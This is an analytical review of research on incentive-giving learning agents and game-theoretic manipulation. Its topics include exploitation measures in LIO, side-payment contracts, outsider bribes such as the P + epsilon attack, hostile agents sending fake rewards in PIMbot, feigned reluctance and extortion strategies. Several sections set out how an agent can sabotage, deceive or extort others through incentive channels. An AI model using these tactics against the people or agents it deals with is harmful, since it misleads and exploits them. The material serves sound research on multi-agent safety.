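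Chelărescu cut the reward because his measure could not detect exploitation in the original game. In that game, an independent learner gets 10 at the door when the other happens to be at the lever, so both learn to run for the door. They then find it closed and lose 1 each. An unpaid worker at the lever also loses 1, so the measure gives −1 − (−1) = 0, even though the worker's partner collects 10. The worker could have had 0 by staying where it was, as in the modified game, but the measure compares it with independent learners that happened to learn badly.

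Chelărescu acknowledges that exploitation is not always easy to show, and suggests that some games may need a different approach. One alternative is to measure regret, the quantity that no-regret learners keep low. Here, regret is the difference between the worker's return and what the best single action would have earned against its partner's actual behaviour. Staying at the start would have earned 0 in either version of the game, so the unpaid worker's regret is 1 in both. But this calculation holds the partner's behaviour fixed, and if the worker had refused from the beginning, its partner might have gone to the lever itself.

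The measure can also give false alarms. It compares two separately trained groups episode by episode, so a LIO agent that only learns more slowly will appear exploited for a while. Since the measure replaces negative values with zero, random variation in the returns will also produce a positive average even if the two groups do equally well.

### Why refusing payments ended cooperation

Chelărescu then gave the agents an extra action, "reject reward", which discards any incoming reward. The recipient does not learn from a reward it rejects, but the giver still loses the amount it sent. He hoped that agents would reject low offers and that givers would learn to send at least enough to make up for what the recipient lost by cooperating. In the modified Escape Room, exploitation fell, but so did cooperation. Neither agent settled on a fair reward, and both ended up at the start, with a reward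 of 0.

This result is unsurprising because the range of acceptable payments is narrow. Suppose a worker can reject a payment while still going to the lever, and does so a fraction q of the time. If the giver offers p each time, the worker receives (1 − q)p on average, which must exceed 1. The giver loses the full p, which must be less than 1.1. Both conditions can hold only if q is below 1/11, or about 9%. With a door reward of 10, they can hold as long as the worker rejects less than 90% of payments.

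Random exploration alone could have pushed the rate above 9%. In LIO's default settings for this game, half of all actions are random at the start of training. If half of those random actions included a rejection, the worker would reject a quarter of its payments before it had learned anything. The giver would then lose more by paying than it gained, and would learn to stop. The thesis does not report how often the agents rejected payments, so this explanation is untested. The thesis is also unclear about whether an agent that rejects a payment can still make a move. The formal definition adds rejection to the list of ordinary moves, but the conclusion describes an agent as rejecting a payment and making a move together.

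The agents also had little chance to learn when to refuse a payment. Accepting one raises the recipient's return in that episode. Any benefit of refusing comes many episodes later, because the recipient has not learned a habit that its partner can exploit. The same delay makes a plain "give reward" action hard to learn.

The reject action also does not help an agent that already has the habit. The worker in the first experiment was losing reward because it kept going to the lever after the payments had stopped, when there was nothing left to reject. It needed to notice the change and stop working, and the new action did not make that easier. The reject action could protect the worker only by preventing it from learning to cooperate for pay.

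Chelărescu proposes that the recipient instead make the same kind of calculation as a LIO giver. It would estimate how accepting a payment would change its own policy, and accept only if the new policy served it better. He did not test this. A recipient that looked only one update ahead, as LIO does, could still miss a withdrawal that came hundreds of episodes later.

### When the giver loses

In Cleanup, the agent that paid lost out. One LIO agent cleaned the river and got a return of about +100, while the other collected apples, paid the cleaner and got about −60. Independent learners got about +5 each. The LIO pair had the higher total, 40 against 10, but the harvester's exploitation was 65 by Chelărescu's measure. The roles were also unstable, because the cleaner stopped cleaning whenever the harvester cut its payments enough to try to make a profit.

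The default settings may explain most of this loss. In Yang and colleagues' version of Cleanup, an episode lasts at most 50 steps and a payment cannot exceed 2, so a cleaner can receive at most 100 per episode. If Chelărescu used the same limits, the cleaner's return of +100 would mean the harvester paid the maximum at nearly every step. The harvester's return of −60 would then be about 40 from apples minus 100 in payments. LIO's training in Cleanup barely penalises the harvester for payments, so it had little reason to limit them. Chelărescu's returns, however, appear to deduct them in full.

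In Escape Room, where LIO's training gives the cost of payments far more weight, the giver stopped paying and the worker lost. Weighting cost heavily protects the giver from overpaying, but it also gives the giver more reason to stop paying once the recipient has learned to cooperate. The reject action would not have helped the harvester, because it lets an agent turn down payments but doesn't limit what the agent spends.

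## Can promises of payment make rational players worse off?

The worker at the lever lost out because it was slow to notice that its payments had stopped. Players who know all the payoffs and reason without error would notice at once, but promises of payment can still make them worse off. These promises can come from other players or from an outsider, who may never have to pay.

### When two players promise to pay each other

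*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; journal version 2005) adds a stage before an ordinary game. In that stage, all players simultaneously make public, binding promises about what they will pay one another after each possible outcome. They then choose their actions, knowing how the promises have changed the payoffs. Since everyone has full information and contracts cost nothing, one might expect the players to arrange the efficient outcome, the one with the highest total payoff.

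In one example, each of two players decides whether to spend 5 on a unit of something that benefits both. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. The result is a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Column contributes | Column holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row holds back** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each promises the other 2 for contributing. A player who contributes now gets 2 if the other contributes and 1 if not, against 2 and 0 for holding back, so contributing is never worse. These promises would solve the dilemma, but the row player can gain by changing its own. It can offer 1.1 for every contribution, including the ones it makes itself, while the column player's promise of 2 stands:

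| | Column contributes | Column holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Row holds back** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The row player now owes 1.1 whenever it contributes, which cancels more than half of what it would receive for contributing. This commits it to not contributing, because that is now better for it whatever the column player does. The column player can see this and still contributes, because it gets 0.1 by contributing and 0 otherwise. The row player gets 2.9 instead of 2, but the total falls from 4 to 3.

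Jackson and Wilkie attribute the failure to each player's "solo" payoff, the most it could get if it alone could make promises. In this game the solo payoff is 3, since a player can pay just over 1 for the other's contribution, withhold its own and keep just under 3. With two players, neither will accept less than its solo payoff, because it can promise back whatever the other has promised and then add the promises it would have made alone. They can't both get 3, because the game yields at most 4 in total. So no fixed set of promises is stable, and in the only equilibria the players choose their promises at random.

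Small changes in the payoffs can reverse this. Suppose each player gets 3 if both contribute and 1 if both hold back. If only one holds back, that player gets 4 and the contributor gets 0. The solo payoff is still 3, but mutual contribution now gives each player that much. The players can keep mutual contribution stable if each promises to pay the other 1 after holding back alone. The prison-sentence version of the Prisoner's Dilemma passes the same test, since its solo payoff is −1, the same as the payoff from mutual silence.

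In the public-goods game, promises fail to secure cooperation, but they do not leave anybody below the 0 that both would have had without them. Another of Jackson and Wilkie's games is more troubling:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Without promises, Up and Left form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. With promises, the row player can offer enough to make Centre the column player's best choice whatever the row player does, and then play Middle. It keeps almost 3, because nearly all the money it promises is for outcomes that will not occur. The column player can likewise make Down the row player's best choice and then play Right. Since each player has a solo payoff of 3 and no outcome gives both that much, the efficient equilibrium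 does not survive. Payments between the players do not change their total, which is 4 at Up and Left and 3 or 0 at every other outcome.

This seems to conflict with the proof by Kolumbus and colleagues that two users cannot lose from payments in equilibrium. But the proof relies on a user being able to hand back the payments it receives, and Jackson and Wilkie point out that a player cannot cancel promises that the other player picks at random.

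They also argue that it makes little difference whether players announce their promises together or in turn, as long as each can respond to the other. *Alternate contracts for side payments* partly disagrees. It considers efficient outcomes that were already equilibria, as in the three-by-three game, and finds that offers made in turn preserve more of this efficiency than simultaneous offers do. It does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the efficient outcome was not already an equilibrium.

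### Why a third player helps

When three or more players can promise payments, they can still sustain every Nash equilibrium of the original game. They can also sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does.

The number of players matters because it affects how easily others can cancel a commitment. Suppose player A wants to assure the others that it will contribute, so it promises to pay each of them a large sum M if it does not. If there is only one other player, that player can cancel the commitment by promising M back. If there are two, player B would have to promise back 2M while receiving only M from A, which would cost B far more than it could gain. The third player does not need to have any moves in the game, so two players could use an outsider to hold their deposits.

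Cooperation then becomes possible but is not assured, because mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium of a many-player dilemma and can still be the outcome. The result assumes that players make their promises separately. If all players but one coordinate, they can cancel the remaining player's commitments, and Jackson and Wilkie expect the two-player problem to return in many games.

### Promises that cost nothing

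An outsider who wants to influence a game has an advantage over the players, because it can promise payments for outcomes that its own promises prevent, so it never has to make those payments. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an outsider who cannot change the rules, forbid any action or fine anyone. It can only promise payments, and the players believe it. The paper's only assumption about the players' reasoning is that nobody uses a dominated action, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

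In the opening example, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone gets 6 from the fast provider or 4 from the slow one. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. The outsider wants them to separate, so it promises to pay agent 1 10 units if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 10 units if both choose the slow one.

Agent 1 now does better on the fast provider whatever agent 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2). Agent 2 does better on the slow one whatever agent 1 does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). The promises therefore lead them to choose different providers, and because they don't collide, neither has to pay.

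Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cheapest way to bring about a particular outcome z costs

k(z) = Σᵢ (the most player i could gain by departing from z alone).

The outsider has to pay each player that much at z. It also has to promise payments for other outcomes, so that each player's choice stays attractive if the others do something else, but it never has to make those payments. The cost is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the prison-sentence dilemma, getting both suspects to stay silent costs 2, because each would gain 1 by testifying, while keeping them both testifying costs nothing.

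### Steering players into a worse outcome

The formula does not depend on whether the equilibrium is good or bad for the players. Suppose two players get 5 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Both A and B are equilibria, and players who can talk beforehand would presumably pick A. An outsider then promises 6 to anyone who plays B while the other plays A:

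| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **You play A** | 5 | 0 |
| **You play B, before the promise** | 0 | 2 |
| **You play B, after the promise** | 6 | 2 |

The promise has turned an easy coordination problem into a Prisoner's Dilemma, because B is now better whatever the other player does. Both players rationally choose B and get 2 each, for a total of 4 instead of the 10 they would have had at A. The outsider pays nothing because nobody plays A.

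*Manipulation in Games* (Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues, 2007) studies outsiders who want to harm the players, called malicious mechanism designers. In its example, two bank robbers can stay silent, testify against each other or confess to the robbery. Without promises of payment, both testify and serve three years. If either confessed, both would serve four.

The police chief then offers each robber a deal. A robber who confesses while his partner testifies gets two years off. One who confesses while his partner stays silent goes free and receives money worth another year. Confessing is now better if the partner testifies or stays silent, and no worse if the partner confesses. Both confess, so neither qualifies for a deal, and each serves four years. This adds two years to their combined sentences, and the chief doesn't have to pay them or grant any reduction.

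Eidenbenz and colleagues measure such an attack by its malicious leverage:

(lowest total the players might have got without promises) − (their total after the promises + 2 × payments).

Payments count twice because the outsider loses the money and its victims gain it. A negative result counts as zero. In the robbers' case, if we measure payoffs as years saved from a four-year sentence, the leverage is 2 − 0 = 2.

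This measure counts an attack as damaging only if it leaves the players below the worst result they could have reached on their own. In the game with A and B, both actions are reasonable before the promise, so the players might have failed to coordinate and got 0. The formula gives 0 − 4, so the leverage is zero, even though players who would have settled on A lose 6 between them.

The cost of bringing about one chosen outcome is easy to calculate. If the outsider would accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest promises is much harder. Monderer and Tennenholtz offered a proof that this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011), in *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*, found an error in the proof, and *Game Implementation* (2022) later established the result even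 for two players. This difficulty gives potential victims little protection, since an attacker can pick one bad equilibrium and use the simple formula.

### The P + epsilon bribe

In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes the same trick aimed at a voting system, an idea he credits to Andrew Miller. Some blockchain projects had proposed to establish facts about the outside world by asking users to vote and paying a reward P to everyone who votes with the majority. If each voter expects the others to be truthful, voting truthfully pays.

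The attacker commits to pay P + ε, slightly more than the reward, to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if that answer loses. With P at 10 and ε at 0.1, a voter faces these payoffs:

| | Majority votes truthfully | Majority votes falsely |
|---|---|---|
| **Vote truthfully** | 10 | 0 |
| **Vote falsely** | 10.1 | 10 |

Voting falsely is better for a voter whether the attack succeeds or fails. If everyone reasons like this, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker still needs to show that it could pay, because with 100 voters a failed attack could cost it as much as 49 × 10.1 = 494.9.

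The voters themselves lose nothing here, because each collects 10 whichever answer wins. The harm falls on whoever relies on the vote.

Buterin also applies the argument to Bitcoin. Miners, who add new entries to its ledger, earned 25 bitcoins for working on the version of the ledger that won and nothing for working on a losing one. An attacker could make their own version the better choice by promising miners 25.01 bitcoins if they worked on it and it lost. The argument is theoretical and not based on a recorded attack, and Buterin acknowledges that Bitcoin had survived despite the flaw. He suggests that enough participants may be altruistic to make attackers doubt their chances of success.

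### What weakens the attack

All of these attacks depend on the players believing the promise. In the game with A and B, suppose a player thinks the outsider will pay with probability r. Playing B against A is then worth 6r on average, which beats 5 only if r is above 5/6. If r is below 5/6, B is no longer dominant, and a player who expects the other to play A does better by playing A too. The outsider could offset this doubt by promising more, but only if the players believe it can afford the larger sum.

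Even a promise that players only half believe can undermine their trust in each other. Without a promise, a player should switch to B only if it thinks the other player is more than 5/7 (about 71%) likely to play B. If it thinks the outsider is 50% likely to pay, that threshold falls to 50%.

The outsider must also observe what the players do, because its payments depend on their actions. Eidenbenz and colleagues also assume that the outsider knows everyone's payoffs and that the players do not collude. The attack would fail if the two players could make a binding agreement to choose A. An informal agreement would not be enough, because each player would still gain 1 by breaking it.

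The players could also answer with promises of their own. Suppose each commits to pay the other 3 if it chooses B while the other chooses A. A player who chooses B against A then keeps only 3 of the outsider's 6, which is less than the 5 from choosing A. A player who chooses A against B gets 3, which is more than the 2 from also choosing B. A is now dominant, so both players choose it and nobody pays anything. The outsider could raise its offer, but it could no longer count on getting both players to choose B without paying them.

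Agreements are harder to reach among many voters. Buterin considers a plan in which 51% vote truthfully and 49% vote falsely, so that the truth wins and the group also collects the bribe. But each truthful voter would earn more by voting falsely, so the plan fails unless something binds the voters to it. He prefers to require large deposits, which voters lose if they are in a narrow minority. The attack can still work, but only if the promised bribe exceeds the deposit as well as the reward.

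These results also assume that players can work out the effect of a promise before anyone has been paid. If two reinforcement learners had settled on A, the outsider's promise would have no effect until one of them happened to try B and collected 6. So the outsider would have to pay during training, but only until both agents had moved to B, where neither gains by switching back to A alone.

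## What can a hostile agent do with the incentive channel?

Unlike an outsider who promises payments, a member of the group doesn't have to convince the other agents that it will deliver, because its incentives go directly into their training. A member built or trained to cause harm can misuse this channel by rewarding the others for useless behaviour or by misleading the agents that reward it.

The first direct test of a hostile member seems to come from robotics. Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PIMbot*, placed one hostile agent among ordinary LIO agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Escape Room, which they ran with simulated wheeled robots. ER(N, M) stands for an Escape Room with N agents, M of which must go to the lever. They used ER(2,1), ER(4,2) and ER(4,3), kept LIO's settings and made 10 runs in each environment. The hostile agent did one of four things:

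- It ignored incentives, learning only from its environment reward, but went on paying the others as a LIO agent would.
- It sent each of the others a constant fake reward of 50, whatever they did.
- It did nothing and stayed at the start.
- It trained in reverse, to make its own reward as small as possible.

### Ignoring payments

The agent that ignored incentives consistently earned more than the others in the Escape Room games ER(2,1) and ER(4,2) and in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also helped the group solve Escape Room in fewer episodes: 12,500 instead of 20,000 in ER(2,1) (37.5% fewer), and 10,500 instead of 14,000 in ER(4,2) (25% fewer).

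A likely reason is that ordinary LIO agents first have to settle who works and who leaves, and each can pay the other to go to the lever. Payments cannot draw the hostile agent there, so it heads for the door and the others fill the remaining places. In an ordinary group, some agent also gets the door and earns more than the workers, but the attack fixes in advance which agent that will be. The workers lose out if the payments they receive do not cover their loss of 1.

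In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the group does lose. The hostile agent reached its maximum reward, which requires it to defect while its partner cooperates. The pair's total is therefore −3 instead of −2, as it was when a LIO agent played an ordinary learner.

### Why fake rewards stop the work

Nikkhoo and colleagues chose an incentive of 50 because it exceeds anything an agent can earn in Escape Room. It is also far above LIO's cap of 2, but the receiving agents don't check the amount. The group had some success during the first 1,800 episodes, while the agents were still exploring, but then its success rate fell sharply.

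Nikkhoo and colleagues explain that the fake reward swamps everything else, so the recipient gets about 50 whatever it does. The gradient that should improve its policy is therefore zero, and the policy stops changing. *PIMbot* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same name, repeats this explanation.

A short calculation, which neither paper makes, suggests that it is wrong. Suppose a recipient chooses once, with equal probability, between the lever (−1) and staying put (0). Each update pushes its policy toward the action it has just taken, in proportion to the reward. If we count a push toward the lever as positive, the pushes are:

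| | After going to the lever | After staying | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No fake reward** | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Fake reward of 50** | +49 | −50 | −0.5 |

The average push is the same, because adding a constant doesn't change the difference between two actions. This also holds over many steps if every episode has the same length. But individual pushes now vary about 100 times as much around their average. A policy could get stuck on whichever action it happened to try early, since every try earns a large boost.

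A policy that stopped changing would not explain the collapse either. An untrained network picks each of the three positions with roughly equal probability, and in ER(2,1) two of the nine combinations put one agent at the lever and the other at the door. An episode of the original game lasts up to five steps, so two agents acting at random would open the door in about 72% of episodes. The success rate could only collapse if the policies moved away from random play.

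The length of the episode is a better explanation. An episode of Escape Room ends when an agent leaves, so a recipient that gets 50 per step collects 250 only if the door stays shut for all five steps. If the door opens on the first step, a worker gets 49 and an agent that leaves gets 60. The fake reward therefore trains the recipients to keep the door shut, and the gradient is far from zero.

Every episode of the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same number of rounds, so a constant fake reward should add noise without favouring either action. This is a deduction from the rules that an experiment could check. Nikkhoo and colleagues report the effect of fake rewards only for Escape Room.

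Recipients could defend themselves by discarding anything above LIO's limit of 2 if the size of the payment does the damage, but that limit is too high if the damage comes from the reward for staying. In ER(4,2), the two other honest agents can give a worker at most a combined 4. A worker whose move opens the door at once then gets 4 − 1 + C, where C is the hostile agent's constant gift per step. It gets 5C if the door stays shut, which is more whenever C is above 0.75.

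Chelărescu's measure of exploitation would not detect this attack, because the recipients do better than ever when incentives are counted. The attack harms whoever wanted the door opened. It also harms the hostile agent, which gives up its own chance at the reward of 10, so the attack makes sense only as sabotage. LIO does little to discourage this, because the giver's policy is not trained on the loss from its gifts. Under a zero-sum rule, the hostile agent would lose up to 250 per recipient in every episode. That would deter an attacker that wants reward, but a saboteur might accept the loss unless the rule also stopped it from giving more than it has.

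### A spare worker

When the hostile agent did nothing, the success rate was zero in ER(2,1) and ER(4,3), but the group still solved ER(4,2). Training in reverse gave much the same pattern. In ER(N,M), an escape takes M agents at the lever and at least one at the door. One idle agent leaves N − 1 others, so the group can succeed only if N is at least M + 2. ER(4,2) just meets this condition, and the other two versions do not.

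Li and colleagues give a general version of the condition, but they count the remaining agents as N minus the number the task needs. That count would predict failure in ER(4,2), where the group succeeded.

A spare worker helps the group complete the task despite an idle agent, but does less to protect the group's reward. Nikkhoo and colleagues write that the agents in ER(4,2) still reached the best total. Under the original rules, however, every agent at the open door collects 10. Four willing agents can therefore make 18, with two at the lever and two at the door, while three can make 8. If the simulated game kept those rules, the idle agent reduced the group's possible reward by more than half.

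Neither of these attacks uses the incentive channel. An idle agent would block ER(4,3) among learners of any kind. The attacks do show that incentives cannot repair the damage, because they work only on agents that learn to raise their reward. An agent that trains in reverse would learn to avoid whatever the others rewarded it for doing.

Spare capacity gives little protection against fake rewards. A hostile agent that idles removes only one worker, but it can send fake rewards to every other member at once, including the spare one. Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest redesigning tasks to need fewer robots, though they do not test this. The redesign helps if the group stays the same size. Shrinking the group as well would remove the spare worker.

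### An attacker that learns

In the original experiments, the hostile agent followed a fixed plan. Li and colleagues instead give it an objective with two parts. The first is the gap between its own reward and the average reward of the others, minus the cost of its incentives. The second is the group's total reward, which the agent tries to raise or lower depending on the setting of a switch. At each update, a controller weights the two parts, looking for a step that improves both. If the agent exceeds its budget for incentives, it must stop giving them until the next episode. Li and colleagues report that their attacks can lower task success, and they extend the tests to Stag Hunt, another social dilemma, and to a small computer of the kind used in robots.

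This objective is more hostile than LIO's, since an agent trying to widen the gap benefits when another agent loses reward, even if its own reward doesn't rise. But it would discourage the fake-reward attack, because both parts of the objective count incentives as reward to the recipient. A gift of 50 therefore shrinks the attacker's lead and raises the group's total. To keep the door shut, an attacker would need an objective that counted only environment reward or the number of escapes.

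### Paying rivals to stay away

Fake rewards stop a group from working without enriching the attacker. In Chelărescu's Harvest scenario, which he did not test, gifts could also enrich the attacker by keeping the other agents away from the apples.

The giver has to reward the recipient more for staying in one place than for roaming, and the difference must exceed what the recipient could gain by looking for apples. A constant gift would not be enough if every episode has the same length, because the recipient would get it whether it stayed or roamed. With a large enough difference, training makes roaming rarer. The recipient then comes across fewer distant apples, so it has less experience that could lead it to roam again.

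Suppose four rivals would each collect 20 apples per episode. The giver sends each of them a reward of 21 to stay put and picks the 80 apples they leave. If gifts don't reduce the giver's own reward, it gains 80. If they do, it gives away 84 and ends up with a net loss of 4.

The giver can profit if it stops giving incentives and the rivals stay put out of habit, though the zero-sum rule seems to make the scheme pointless until then. If it gives incentives for 100 episodes, it loses 400. After it stops, it recovers the 400 in five episodes and gains 80 in each one after that. The worker that received no incentive in the one-sided Escape Room lost reward in the same way, although nobody had planned it.

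While the payments last, it is hard to say whether the rivals are harmed, since each gets 21 instead of 20. If the payments are money or something else of value, the rivals have sold their apples at a small profit. But if the payments are only numbers added to a training signal, the rivals' owners have lost the whole harvest, and a measure that includes incentives will not show this loss.

An observer cannot identify an attack from the payments alone either. In Harvest, agents need to leave apples on the trees, so a cooperative giver might also pay others to keep away from a patch with few apples. Hostile and cooperative payments can both raise the giver's harvest, and LIO would reinforce both. The observer would have to look at who ends up with the apples.

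### Recipients that feign reluctance

A recipient can misuse the channel by pretending to be harder to persuade than it is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers agent B's reward by 1 and raises agent A's by 2. Suppose B would cooperate for an incentive of 1.1 but refuses it for 20 rounds, until A raises the offer to 1.9. B forgoes a net gain of 0.1 in each of those rounds, or 2 in all, but then earns 0.8 more per round than it would have at 1.1, so it recovers the loss within three rounds of the higher offer.

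A recipient that always refuses to cooperate would probably not get large payments from a LIO giver. A payment has almost no effect on the next update of a recipient that always refuses or always cooperates, so the cost term would reduce the offer. Payments have the most effect on a recipient that cooperates half the time, so a recipient seeking large payments might do best to keep doing so. No experiment here has tested this strategy.

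Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) study a related pretence in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*. In their simulation, a regulator pays travellers, who do not learn by reinforcement, to cycle. The regulator pays more to types of people who are less willing to cycle, so a willing cyclist might pose as a motorist.

A traveller of type k cycles with probability

pₖ(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(mₖ + y)/θ)).

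Here y is the payment for a bike trip, mₖ is how much more this type values cycling than the alternatives, and θ sets how random its choices are. Before each trip the regulator looks at the traveller's earlier choices, picks the type that makes them most probable and offers the payment for that type. The regulator wants to keep the sum of pollution, congestion and its own spending low.

Earlier models let the recipient declare a type and had the giver believe it at once. Under that assumption, lying costs nothing. Araldo and colleagues instead make the pretender act the part, by cycling only as often as the type it imitates. Its advantage over an honest traveller is then

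advantage = gain from larger payments − cost of acting against its own preferences.

They fitted three types to London travel records and simulated 18 trips, 100 times over. The table gives the total advantage of a cyclist who poses as another type:

| Feigned type | Payment per bike trip | Regulator believes it at once | Regulator learns from choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-transport user | £0.15 | +£1.47 | −£2.99 |
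| Motorist | £0.91 | +£10.04 | −£2.87 |

The reason is easiest to see per trip. An honest cyclist gets no payment. It cycles on 52% of trips and values each of those 36p above the alternative, so its average gain over all trips is 19p. A cyclist that has convinced the regulator it is a motorist gains 127p on each bike trip (the same 36p plus a 91p payment), but it can cycle on only 4.8% of trips, so its average gain is 6p. If the regulator took its word, it could cycle on 59% of trips and gain 74p on average.

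### When honesty pays

Araldo and colleagues prove that honesty is the better choice in every round t that satisfies

t < 1 + (2/I)(C/R)².

C is the smallest cost of the pretence at any payment on offer. R is the most that larger payments could add to the pretender's average, given how rarely it collects them. I measures how much a single choice can reveal about the type. With the London figures, the formula gives the regulator about 25 rounds of protection against a cyclist posing as a motorist. The proof also supports the stronger claim that this pretence loses however long it lasts, because the gain can never exceed R, which is about 5p here, while C is about 17p.

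They also conclude that a regulator may benefit when types are hard to tell apart, because this limits how far a pretender can shift its payments. But types that behave alike are also easy to imitate. As two types become nearly identical, C² and I shrink at the same rate, so the number of protected rounds given by the formula stays about the same.

The London result depends on two features that the test games lack. First, the cyclist likes cycling, so it loses something when it takes the car, whereas an agent that stays away from the lever gives up only the incentive. Second, a payment of 91p raises a motorist's cycling only from 3.8% of trips to 4.8%, so a cyclist posing as a motorist rarely collects it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that holds out for an incentive of 1.9 can cooperate in every round once it gets that amount, and still look like an agent that needed it.

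Araldo and colleagues also assume that a pretender copies the other type's habits exactly and indefinitely, because people have a limited capacity for planning. That is reasonable for commuters, but a learning agent could find out how little honest behaviour it needs to keep up the pretence.

Suppose the regulator in the London example had to distinguish only cyclists from motorists. At a payment of 91p, a bike trip is about three times as strong evidence that the traveller is a cyclist as any other trip is that the traveller is a motorist. A cyclist could therefore ride on almost a quarter of its trips and still pass for a motorist, averaging 32p per trip compared with 19p if it behaved honestly. If the regulator also had to consider public-transport users, the trick would fail because it would mistake the cyclist for one of them and offer only 15p.

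## Can one agent extort cooperation from another?

A recipient that holds out for a higher payment is bargaining over how to split the gains from cooperation. Two players who meet repeatedly can bargain in the same way without payments, because each can reward the other by cooperating in later rounds and punish it by defecting. One player can choose these responses so that the other does best by cooperating, even though the first player gets most of the gain.

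Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that do this and need to remember only the previous round. They call them zero-determinant strategies, after the algebra in their proof. In their main example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. An extortioner X can make the long-run averages satisfy

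X's average − P = χ × (Y's average − P).

P is the payoff from mutual defection, here 1, and χ is the extortion factor, a number above 1 that X chooses. X's gain over mutual defection is always χ times Y's.

### How one player fixes the split

The table gives one such strategy for χ = 3. The middle column shows X's gain over P in the last round minus three times Y's gain.

| Last round | X's gain − 3 × Y's gain | Chance that X cooperates next |
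|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

A negative number means that X got less than its intended share, and X may then switch from cooperating to defecting. A positive number means that X got more, and it may switch back. The chance of a switch is the number's absolute value divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, for example, the chance is 4/26, which leaves an 11/13 chance that X cooperates again.

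*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that strategies of this kind enforce the relation. The proof uses the fact that X cannot switch to defection twice without switching back in between, so over a long game the two kinds of switch are equally common. The numbers in the middle column, which set the chances of switching, must therefore average zero. That average is X's gain minus three times Y's, so X's gain must be three times Y's.

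Nothing in this argument depends on how Y plays. Y can change how much the two players gain, but not the ratio:

| How often Y cooperates | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 41/11 ≈ 3.73 | 21/11 ≈ 1.91 |

X defects in 4 of every 11 rounds when Y always cooperates, yet always cooperating is still Y's best reply. Press and Dyson also prove that a longer memory would not help Y.

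X can't take everything, because Y must have some reason to cooperate. As χ grows, the most Y can earn falls toward 1, the payoff it could get by defecting. X's average payoff never exceeds 13/3, or about 4.33.

Y gets a poor deal but is not exploited, since 1.91 is more than the 1 it would get by refusing. The pair's total is 5.64, only slightly below the 6 from mutual cooperation.

Press and Dyson expect that a player that only adjusts its strategy to raise its own score, as a reinforcement learner does, will tend to give in. In each of ten simulations with χ = 5, such a player reached the outcome in which X averaged 3.94 and Y 1.59. A player that realises X might change its strategy can instead refuse to cooperate and hope for better terms, but this is pointless if X has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention.

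### Extortioners in a population

Extortion works badly against other extortioners. If two players each insist on gaining three times as much as the other, both demands can be met only when both gain nothing. In a population where players copy successful strategies, extortioners do worse as they spread because they meet each other more often. Hilbe and colleagues found that evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations, where outscoring one's opponent matters more than scoring well.

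Extortioners could still help larger populations escape mutual defection. Against a defector, an extortioner does as well as another defector would, so extortioners can spread by chance in a population of defectors. More cooperative strategies then replace the extortioners.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study zero-determinant strategies that fix how the players share losses. A generous player measures both scores against R, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and enforces

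partner's shortfall from R = χ × own shortfall from R,

with χ between 0 and 1. If the partner defects, both lose, but the generous player loses more. It never outscores its partner. Even so, simulated populations of 100 players that began with extortion moved toward generosity, because generous players do well with each other.

Too much generosity leaves a strategy open to replacement. Stewart and Plotkin prove that in a population of N players, natural selection cannot favour replacing a generous zero-determinant strategy if χ is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1). For 100 players the threshold is about 0.51, so a strategy meets this condition if a partner that spoils cooperation loses at least about half as much as the generous player does.

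These results assume that extortioners have to play one another. Hilbe and colleagues also modelled two separate populations, such as hosts and their microbes, whose members play only against the other population. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, the hosts came to extort them and received more than 90% of the gains on average. Fast adaptation helped the microbes at first, but in the long run they adapted to whatever terms the hosts set.

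Extortioners can also prosper if they recognise each other. According to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), zero-determinant strategies that recognise each other can be stable and exploit all other strategies. This could matter for learning agents if many copies of one program can identify each other in a mixed group.

### When people refuse

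In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 people each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous, without telling them that their opponent was a program. In theory, people would earn the most against any of the programs by always cooperating, but they cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% against the generous ones.

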